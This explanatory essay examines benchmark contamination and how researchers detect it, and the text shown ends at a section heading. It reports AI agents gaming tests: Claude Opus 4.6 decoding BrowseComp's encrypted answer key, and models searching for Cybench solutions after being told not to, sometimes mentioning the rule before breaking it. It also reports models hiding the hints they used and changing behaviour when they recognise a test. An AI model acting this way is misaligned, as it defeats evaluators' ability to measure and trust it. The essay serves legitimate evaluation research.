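Altering a task gives clearer evidence of a remembered answer if the model keeps following the old version. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, agents carry out tasks on a command line, and tests hidden from them check the results. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, output rules found only in those tests. Qin and colleagues' summary of the report says this happened in 23.3% of attempts, compared with none for the earlier Kimi K3. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, the model kept applying the old rule.

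Qin and colleagues repeated the search for hidden rules in two ways. They first let the models solve the tasks normally. Then they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list the instructions it had received. The table gives the number of tasks on which a model stated at least one hidden rule:

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
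| When listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, with no limits given for the voices. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This suggests it may have remembered them, but choirs have conventional ranges, and a well-informed musician might guess them. An automatic judge counted the matches, so some may be mistakes.

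Kimi K3's lower figures suggest that guesses and judging errors explain only a minority of the cases, unless the newer model is much better at guessing. The edited task is stronger evidence, because a model working out the rules from the task should have followed the new text.

Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on a share of tasks larger than the 7.5-point gap between the two scores. This does not show that the rules account for its lead, because it might have solved many of those tasks anyway.

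### Reciting the next question

The strongest evidence that a model has seen a test is that it writes out test items that were not in its prompt. Qin and colleagues looked for this in four base models, which have finished the main stage of training but have not yet learned to act as assistants. Testers usually give a base model a few solved examples followed by a question and stop it after its answer, but Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing.

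After answering a question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions in the test set, in order, with their options and correct answers. In one run on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, 14 of the next 15 items matched completely. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it reproduced the benchmark's solutions, along with a misspelling in one of the problems, "examble", that could not have come from the prompt.

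The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored capital letters and spacing but did not accept paraphrases, and a different program that solved the problem did not count. They tested 20 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
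|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The WinoGrande figures are probably false positives for memorization. The benchmark pairs sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having memorized it. This would explain why all four models have similar rates.

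Otherwise, a recitation rate is a minimum estimate of how many items a model remembers, because the model may remember an item without reciting it and the rule doesn't count rephrased items. Recitation also doesn't show how the questions entered the training data. Baidu may have included the test files deliberately, or collected them from the web and failed to filter them out.

### Marking recited answers wrong

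To estimate how much leaked items had raised the models' scores, Qin and colleagues recalculated each score with every recited item marked wrong and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

This adjustment understates ability because it counts every question the model could recite as wrong, even if the model could have solved it without reciting. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.66%, which represents the six problems it did not recite, all of which it solved. On OpenBookQA, its adjusted score was 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

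Leaving the recited items out altogether gives a different picture. On GSM8K, ERNIE was right on about 92% of the questions it recited and 86% of those it did not. For OpenBookQA the figures are about 99% and 97%. The last column below extends this to the whole suite by dividing each adjusted average by the average share of items the model did not recite:

| Model | Original average | Recited items marked wrong | Recited items left out (estimate) |
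|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 83 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 79 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 78 |

On this estimate ERNIE stays in first place, so it falls to last only if we assume it could not have answered any of the recited questions. But the estimate may be too generous, because ERNIE probably memorised some questions it did not recite, and training on most of a benchmark may also improve a model's score on the rest. Its ability without the leak probably lies between the two figures, and recitation alone cannot narrow the range.

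### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and asks it to change the code. Tests the model can't see then check the repair. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 problems in 2024 with help from software engineers, and developers widely used it to measure progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

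One reason was that many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report did not mention. Others checked for fixes to different bugs.

The faults affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems but could not guess these unstated requirements would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was little room for honest improvement.

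The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not explicitly specified in the problem statement. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, a web framework, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might remember the same thing, so this example lies somewhere between expertise and a leaked answer.

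OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to try to draw out details they should not have had. Each of the three reproduced parts of the original repairs or problem statements for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some of them, so another model checked the strongest cases for this, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples the company published.

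These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not report how many problems each model could recall, or what its score would have been without them. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete repair.

### Measuring the effect of exposure

To measure directly what exposure adds, researchers can train one copy of a model on the answers, withhold them from another, and compare the scores. Singh did this with 2,048 new tasks in Python and SQL, a language for querying databases. Each task has a missing value, a meaningless key and four possible values. Only a private record shows which value belongs to the key. Skill cannot supply the answer, so a model that hasn't seen it has to guess, with a 25% chance of being right, as in a card test with four symbols.

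Singh trained two adapters, small sets of additional weights, for each model and language. Adapter A learned the answers to half the tasks and adapter B learned the answers to the other half. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not, which rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were easier. The table gives the scores and the gains in percentage points, including gains on tasks that Singh had reworded or rebuilt with a different database structure or program interface:

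| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All the gains are larger than chance would explain, and they are almost as large when the test is reworded. Paraphrasing a leaked benchmark is therefore unlikely to remove the effect on its own.

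The gains are small, given that the adapters were trained on each answer 32 times in each of two formats. By the first section's formula, gains of this size mean that the models used only 4% to 14% of the leaked answers.

Those percentages do not carry over to ordinary benchmarks. Singh ran the adapters at a reduced scale, between 0.28 and 0.44, which weakened what they had learned. The answers were also arbitrary facts, and solutions that make sense may be easier for a model to remember. The experiment showed that exposure can raise a score even when the wording changes, but the size of the gain depends on the experiment's settings.

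### When exposure makes little difference

Some developers and benchmark authors reply that a test can appear in the training data without changing the score much. This is plausible for two reasons. A model gains nothing from remembering an answer it would have worked out anyway, which may be why ERNIE did almost as well on the OpenBookQA questions it did not recite as on those it did. A model may also fail to recall what it has seen, as StarCoder did with many of the leaked APPS problems.

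Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* applies the second argument to tasks in which an agent must write new code that behaves the same way as a program it can run but not read. The original code is public, so models may have seen it in training. Vetto, which made the benchmark, argues that a model may still be unable to recall that code from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot name A when asked about B. The argument is plausible for long programs, but the comparison does not measure how much these models remember.

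Exposure matters more when the answer is hard to work out and easy to remember. The unstated function names in SWE-bench Verified are an extreme case, because a model that remembers a few words can pass a task it would otherwise be certain to fail. Training on similar questions can also have a large effect. When Spiesberger and colleagues mixed rephrased benchmark questions into Olmo 3's training data at a realistic rate, the model's score rose by about 15%.

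Their training examples included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so some of the gain may have come from imitating better reasoning. To separate the two effects, they would need to compare their model with one trained on equally good reasoning about unrelated questions. Only the developers can run that comparison on the largest commercial models, because outsiders have neither the training data nor the means to train a second copy. Outsiders can instead use a private test set, as long as its questions don't leak.

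## What happens when a model can look up the answers during the test?

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent that knows nothing about a test when it starts may still find the answers before it finishes. Hansel suggested that Hubert Pearce could have left the library unobserved, which would have given him a similar opportunity.

An agent can find an answer by accident, when an ordinary search turns up a page that contains the question and its solution, or it can look for the answers deliberately. A deliberate search spoils the measurement even if the agent's instructions allow any search. If the instructions forbid looking for the answers, the agent has also disobeyed, which raises doubts about how it would behave outside the test.

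Researchers often call all of this cheating. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define cheating as solving a task in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. Under this definition, an agent cheats if it finds a published solution, or if it disables the checks on its work without learning the answer. Because the definition depends on the effect on the test, a high rate of cheating doesn't necessarily mean that a model broke a rule.

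### Answers that turn up in a search

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a web-searching agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. A second model read the pages the agent had opened and judged whether they gave away the answer. It found that they did for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from medical examinations, and for 1% to 8% in each of the other five sets. The older sets leaked more, probably because revision websites and forums have had longer to copy them.

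The agent scored 97.5% on the largest group of leaked MedMCQA questions. It scored 84.4% on questions where a suspicious website appeared in its search results but it opened no page containing the question or answer. If the two groups were equally hard, the leak added 13 points on a quarter of the test, or about three points overall. Web access raised the MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%, so by this estimate most of the improvement came from legitimate research. Wang and colleagues estimated that leaks inflated the score on any of the six sets by at most 4%.

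They also treat a suspicious website in the search results as a sign that the agent was looking for the test. This is weak evidence of intent, because a search engine may list such a site for anyone who searches for a few words of the question.

### BrowseComp's answer key

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Searching is the ability it measures, so a leak occurs only if the agent finds the benchmark's own answers instead of the underlying facts. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it in two ways, as a single agent and as a team in which one agent delegated the research to others. In March 2026 the company revised both scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) because an improved check had found answers taken from benchmark materials:

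| | Single agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from benchmark materials | 3 (0.24%) | 11 (0.87%) |
| Original score | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| Corrected score | 83.73% | 86.57% |

In nine of the team's 11 cases, the model used leaked material without identifying the benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes the other two. After hundreds of failed searches, the model raised the possibility that such an oddly specific question came from a benchmark. It went through possible benchmarks, identified BrowseComp, found the encrypted answer key online and decoded it. In one case it confirmed the answer with an ordinary search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

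The model tried the same approach on 16 more tasks and failed. In four cases it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply. Looking for a shortcut can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

Both corrections came to 0.24 points, but Anthropic calculated them differently. It marked the single agent's three answers wrong. For the team, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the model got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong would have reduced the team's score to 85.94%. The rerun gives a better estimate of what the leaks added, because it shows that the model could find most of these answers without them.

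Teams may be more likely to find leaked answers because they search more, but 14 cases are too few to be sure. If both arrangements were equally prone to leaks, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

Anthropic did not regard the behaviour as an alignment failure, because it had given the model no rule against such searches. That is a fair defence against a charge of disobedience, but the encryption strongly suggests that the benchmark's creators did not want test-takers to read the key. Anthropic also acknowledged concern about how far a model might go to complete a task.

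### Security puzzles with published solutions

The rates were much higher in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of computer security puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The puzzles came from past competitions, and people had published solutions to them. The agents had a command line and a web search tool.

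Each model tried every task once under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained no rule about cheating. The standard version required the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The severe version listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The researchers audited all 1,518 transcripts but left 23 out of the results because one model had hardly attempted the tasks.

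| | No rule | Standard rule | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passed, with or without cheating | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

With no rule against it, 21 of the 22 models cheated, nearly always by searching the web for a solution. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating. They calculate that it inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because that model cheated on eight of its ten passes.

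The other two columns suggest a smaller effect. GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks without cheating under the standard rule. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes under that rule to 20 when told not to cheat. Two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, but both models changed by more than that. Evidently, both could solve many of the puzzles they had previously tried to look up. If the models' real ability is closer to the 34% to 36% they scored when told not to cheat, looking up solutions added about six points to the average score rather than 15.

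The severe warning cut the rate of attempted cheating by about three-quarters. Even so, eight models passed at least one task by cheating, and in seven transcripts a model mentioned the rule before breaking it. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 tasks to 25, while attempts to find the answer in the test's own files or systems rose from 15 tasks to 20. Seven models made such attempts after the severe warning but not when there was no rule. The researchers think the prompts may have redirected some of the cheating, though a rise of five tasks could be due to chance.

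### Why the two studies differ

Claude Opus 4.6 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the gap between 0.87% and 33%. The model tried to cheat on seven of the 23 security puzzles when no rule forbade it, and passed five of those seven. The instructions also cannot explain the gap, because Anthropic had not restricted searches either.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for a published solution, even if the agent then failed the task, while Anthropic counted only answers that came from leaked material. Counting only passes lowers the security figure from 33% to 15%. Adding the 16 failed attempts to Anthropic's 11 BrowseComp cases would raise the BrowseComp figure to about 2%. The security rate is still several times higher on either count.

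The rest is most likely because the security solutions were much easier to find. An agent could search for a puzzle by the name of its competition. The answers to BrowseComp were encrypted, and Anthropic had blocked some websites. An auditor can also recognise a search for a puzzle's solution more easily than a suspicious search on BrowseComp, where every task requires searching. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

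Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported successful cheating in at least 0.3% of their logs, and a later study called Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues say they found more because they used a broader definition, included failed attempts and began with no rule. But including failed attempts cannot explain the difference from Meerkat, since 37.1% of the passes in their own no-rule condition involved cheating.

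The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets rules for its security tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined tried to break those rules at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's Safety Institute tried to cheat* reports rates between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs for five models. Kouremetis and colleagues found similar rates after they forbade cheating. Neither they nor AISI saw a clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

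### A magician watches a card subject

Diaconis had seen a human subject create his own sensory leakage by taking answers during a demonstration. In 1972 Harvard's psychology department invited him, as a magician, to watch Bill Delmore (B.D.), a young man who had produced striking results at Rhine's research foundation. Diaconis saw B.D. glance at the bottom card of a pack he was shuffling, keep track of its position and later name the card as if at random.

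B.D. also took advantage of luck. He rarely said beforehand what would count as a success, so the audience was impressed by many different coincidences. For one demonstration, Diaconis calculated that the chance of at least one such coincidence was more than one in eight.

The other observers were about ten psychologists and five graduate students. When they tried to reconstruct one of the tricks, they confused its details with those of earlier ones. Diaconis called this the "bundle of sticks" phenomenon. A magician repeats an effect by several methods, and the audience rejects the right explanation for one performance because it could not explain another.

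Diaconis advised researchers to include magicians, and psychologists skilled in running experiments, as observers. He argued that published reports seldom reveal the faults that a skilled person in the room can see. For example, when he visited Ted Serios, who claimed to produce photographs by thought, Diaconis secretly swapped about 20 boxes of film for marked ones, which showed how little control the investigators had over their materials.

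Diaconis rejected all the claims about B.D., although the Harvard session he saw was a demonstration and not one of B.D.'s formal experiments. He did so because the published descriptions of those experiments resembled what he had seen. The parapsychologist Edward Kelly, who had tested B.D., published a reply in Zetetic Scholar (1979). Robert Jahn, Princeton's dean of engineering, accepted in the same journal (1980) that fraud had been distressingly common in psychic research, but called it shortsighted to condemn all sincere work for that reason.

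George Hansen later supported Diaconis. He had spent eight years in parapsychology laboratories and also knew conjuring, according to the Psi Encyclopedia's *George P Hansen*. In *The Research with BD and the Legacy of Magical Ignorance* (1992), Hansen concluded that the formal tests were open to cheating in many ways and that leading parapsychologists knew too little about magic to notice. This is a good argument for inviting magicians, but it does not prove that B.D. cheated in those tests.

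### Auditing an agent's transcript

Unlike the audience at Harvard, benchmark auditors have a transcript of an agent's messages and actions. They can examine one run at a time, as often as they like, without relying on memory.

In the Cybench study, where runs averaged about 111 messages, Kouremetis and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge each transcript. After reading several hundred themselves, they found that it missed signs of cheating in the longer ones. They added a program that searched for suspicious queries and commands, but like a magician at an ESP session, they first had to know what to look for. Sonnet then reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements and checked the less certain verdicts.

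An audit can also miss cases the first time. Anthropic found the BrowseComp leaks only after publishing its scores. A better check on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, found three more cases and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. AISI tested its automated monitor on examples of cheating people had already identified, but still treats its rates as minimum estimates.

Asking a model about cheating can't replace an audit. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong in less than half of cases, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

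A transcript can show that an agent opened a page containing the answer, but not whether it would have succeeded without that page. Anthropic addressed this by blocking the leaks and rerunning the questions. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) instead proposes giving the agent either the correct answer or a comparable wrong one. If the score rises with the correct answer but not with the wrong one, the agent is probably using the answer it was given.

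Diaconis rejected every result from a subject he had caught cheating, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues kept a model's clean passes. The difference is reasonable, because the transcript of a clean pass usually shows how the model found and exploited the weakness, and an auditor can check those steps. An ESP hit has no steps to check, so when a known cheat names the right card, an observer who saw nothing suspicious can't tell whether it was ESP, luck or a better trick.

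## Do models notice the cues in a test, and do they say so?

When a model searches the web for an answer, the transcript records the search, but the use of a cue in the question shows up only if the model mentions it. Auditors therefore depend on the model's account of its reasoning. Such accounts can have gaps, as people's do when they respond to a cue without being able to say what it was.

### Sensing a change without seeing it

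In *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, Howe and Webb (2014) showed ten volunteers pairs of photographs of the same woman, one after the other. In 100 pairs, one of nine features changed, such as her glasses or lipstick. In 40 others, called catch trials, only her pose changed. The volunteers said whether a feature had changed and, if they said yes, picked it from a list.

On average, volunteers reported a change in 73 of the 100 changed pairs but picked the right feature in only 60. Guessing could explain some of the other 13, and the 40 unchanged pairs, used as catch trials, show how many. If a volunteer says "yes" to 10 of them, the guessing rate is one in four. If the same volunteer says "no" to 27 real changes, those are three-quarters of the changes the volunteer failed to detect, so the other quarter is 9 lucky guesses. A random pick from nine features is wrong eight times in nine, so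 8 of those 9 trials would have a correct "yes" and the wrong feature. Using each volunteer's own guessing rate, Howe and Webb expected 8.7 such trials. The remaining 4.3 of the 13 were changes that people had detected but not identified (p = 0.014).

Howe and Webb think the volunteers were responding to the picture as a whole. In another experiment, three disks of one colour switched between red and green, which changed the balance of colours on the screen. People detected a change without finding a changed disk in 24.5 trials, compared with 3.2 expected from guessing. When the colours swapped places and the balance stayed the same, they did so in 11.2 trials, compared with 7.6 expected from guessing, a difference that could be chance.

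"We had induced the impression of a sixth sense," Howe told National Geographic. The study suggests an ordinary source for that feeling, and a reason not to treat a card subject's honest "I saw nothing" as proof that nothing leaked. Nobody in the study tried to name a hidden target, although *ESP Is Put to the Test* (Brink, 2014) presented it as proof that ESP does not exist.

Even that goes beyond what the experiment showed. The volunteers knew they had sensed something, and with the disks they often knew there was more red. A card subject would have to get the answer right without noticing any cue. Howe and Webb describe an earlier experiment closer to the card case, in which people who reported no change still did better than chance at choosing which of two rectangles had changed. Other psychologists objected that these people might have remembered that the other rectangle had stayed the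 same.

### Planting a hint

To find out whether a model reports its cues, researchers can plant one:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the model switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, adding hints that pointed to one answer option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. A judge model found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second scoring method gave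 an overall rate of 82.6%.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the reminders of a supposed earlier answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also reports that the result depends on how and where the cue reaches the model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found acknowledgment rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that more explicit hints are one reason for the difference.

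Balepur and colleagues found that reasoning traces exposed planted cues, which fits the upper end of this range. Unlike most planted hints, a leak in a real benchmark points to the right answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, experiments with misleading hints overstate how often a model would report a real leak.

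How often models appear to mention the hint also depends on which text the auditor reads. A keyword search found references to it in about 87.5% of the reasoning but 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but the gap could also arise because final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning.

### Asking the model afterwards

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, added a follow-up question about whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. The main experiment gave 11 models MMLU questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hint was either a tag marking that option as verified or a remark that a user who was usually right believed that option was correct.

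| Instructions | Mentioned the hint unasked | Said afterwards that they had noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 20.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, with a warning that the reasoning is monitored | 21.8% | 98.9% |
| The same, with an order to look for hints and report them | 100% | – |

Mehta concludes that models see the hints and deliberately leave them out, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because the 20.7% covers every question with a hint, including those where the model ignored it. A model that can already correctly answer what GDP stands for has little reason to discuss a tag that claims otherwise. Young counted only the cases where the hint changed the answer, which probably explains much of the gap between the two studies.

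The 99.4% comes from a leading question. When Mehta told models to look for hints in 220 trials that contained none, they reported a hint in 68.2% of them. These trials allow the same kind of correction as Howe and Webb's catch trials. In a follow-up with seven kinds of hint, models told to look reported about 88% of them. If they would have reported a hint 68.2% of the time even without detecting one, they detected only about (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 62%.

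The false-positive rate may be an overestimate. A program counted a response as reporting a cue if it contained a word such as "hint" or "notice", so even "I see no hints here" could count. Mehta acknowledges that nobody checked the program's classifications by hand.

Mehta's counts also conflict. The percentages in the table allow for about 33 denials, but a breakdown of the same experiment lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint, did not mention it and later denied it. Perhaps these models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them. In that case, asking models is a poor way to find out whether a hint influenced them, since models that had followed a hint without mentioning it admitted it in only 65 trials.

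In a further experiment, ordering a model to look for hints lowered its accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of hints it followed from 29.5% to 53.2%.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its two pieces of reasoning were still 96% as similar as when the answers agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

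### Telling a test from real use

Other cues reveal that a test is going on but not its answers. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. One way to measure it is to show a model transcripts and ask whether each comes from a test or from real use. Researchers report the result as AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

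In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested whether models could recognize evaluations, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) in *EvalDetectBench*. Twelve newer models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on Li and colleagues' own 746 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Smaller open models did worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them on Needham's chat transcripts, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

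Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may make it more likely to judge any conversation a test. This doesn't affect AUROC if the increase is the same for tests and real conversations, but Li and colleagues could not confirm that it is. They also found a cue in the measurement itself, because every model they checked rated real conversations written by Claude models as less test-like than those written by other companies' models. The score would therefore be misleading if the Claude transcripts were mainly among the tests or mainly among the real conversations.

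### What gives a test away

Much of the models' apparent skill at spotting tests is recognising benchmark format. Nayan and colleagues used a set of prompts in which some real requests look like benchmark questions and some test questions look like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

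Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a Qwen model to put § in its answer whenever it recognised a test. It did so on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of requests in HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse to help with harmful tasks. An exam question is easy to spot, whereas a harmful request could come from any user. The model also marked 14.8% of real conversations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in simulated office scenarios, how plausible the task was mattered more than how realistic the setting was.

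### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model that can identify a test when asked may not mention it otherwise. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly and colleagues note that the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only these remarks would conclude that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

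Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal that separated tests from real conversations in all six models they examined. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which outputs did. Researchers cannot yet rely on such signals in place of what a model writes. Donnelly and colleagues tried several methods of this kind to predict where their model would put its § sign, and none worked reliably.

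LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 referred to a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made in about 61% of runs on biology benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28% of runs, and Grok 4.5 in none.

To check whether its own instructions led models to mention evaluation, LatchBio compared two versions of a biosecurity benchmark. The first has the agent write its answer to a file called `eval_answer.json`. The second omits all mention of grading and has the agent write "finished" to a file when it is done. Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation in 26% of runs on the first version and 29% on the second. When it was asked to send restricted genetic sequences to suppliers that do not screen orders, its reasoning described this as "presumably" a safety test and discussed what the grader would check.

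Kimi K3 was right that it was in a test, although LatchBio calls this grader nonexistent because the prompt didn't mention one. The instruction to write "finished" was a cue, and the model discussed it in its reasoning. The rates are approximate because they come from a keyword search that includes phrases such as "required fields", which might occur in ordinary work.

By contrast, models rarely referred to a test in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), whose prompts had gone through automated checks for telltale wording. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and MiMo-V2.5 did so in 37 of 44,240. The cleaner prompts may explain this, or these models may write less about tests than Kimi K3 does.

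### Being watched and being tested

To find out whether recognition matters, researchers have to see whether behaviour changes. In October 2026, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, separated the effect of a test from the effect of being watched. They gave four models harmful and harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, with or without a note at the start. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, in percentage points:

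| What the note said | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal, scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The first two notes both mention logging, so the 4.6-point difference between them on harmful requests cannot come from monitoring alone. It may not come entirely from the idea of a test either, because the second note describes the review as a check for compliance with usage policies, which could remind the model of the rules.

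Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a grader would assess the response lowered their compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points on average, while telling them the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Some of these statements may make a model more cautious whether they describe the situation as a test or as real.

In both studies the researchers told the models about the situation, so the models did not have to recognise a test for themselves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment that comes closer to examining whether a model does so. Anthropic weakened features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising tests had been improving its behaviour.

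Other results point to smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that inserting remarks about being tested into models' reasoning, or removing them, changed the answers only slightly at most. But a model can recognize a test without remarking on it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. The difference in style remained even after they eliminated every detectable remark about testing.

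### Why behaviour is easier to distort than ability

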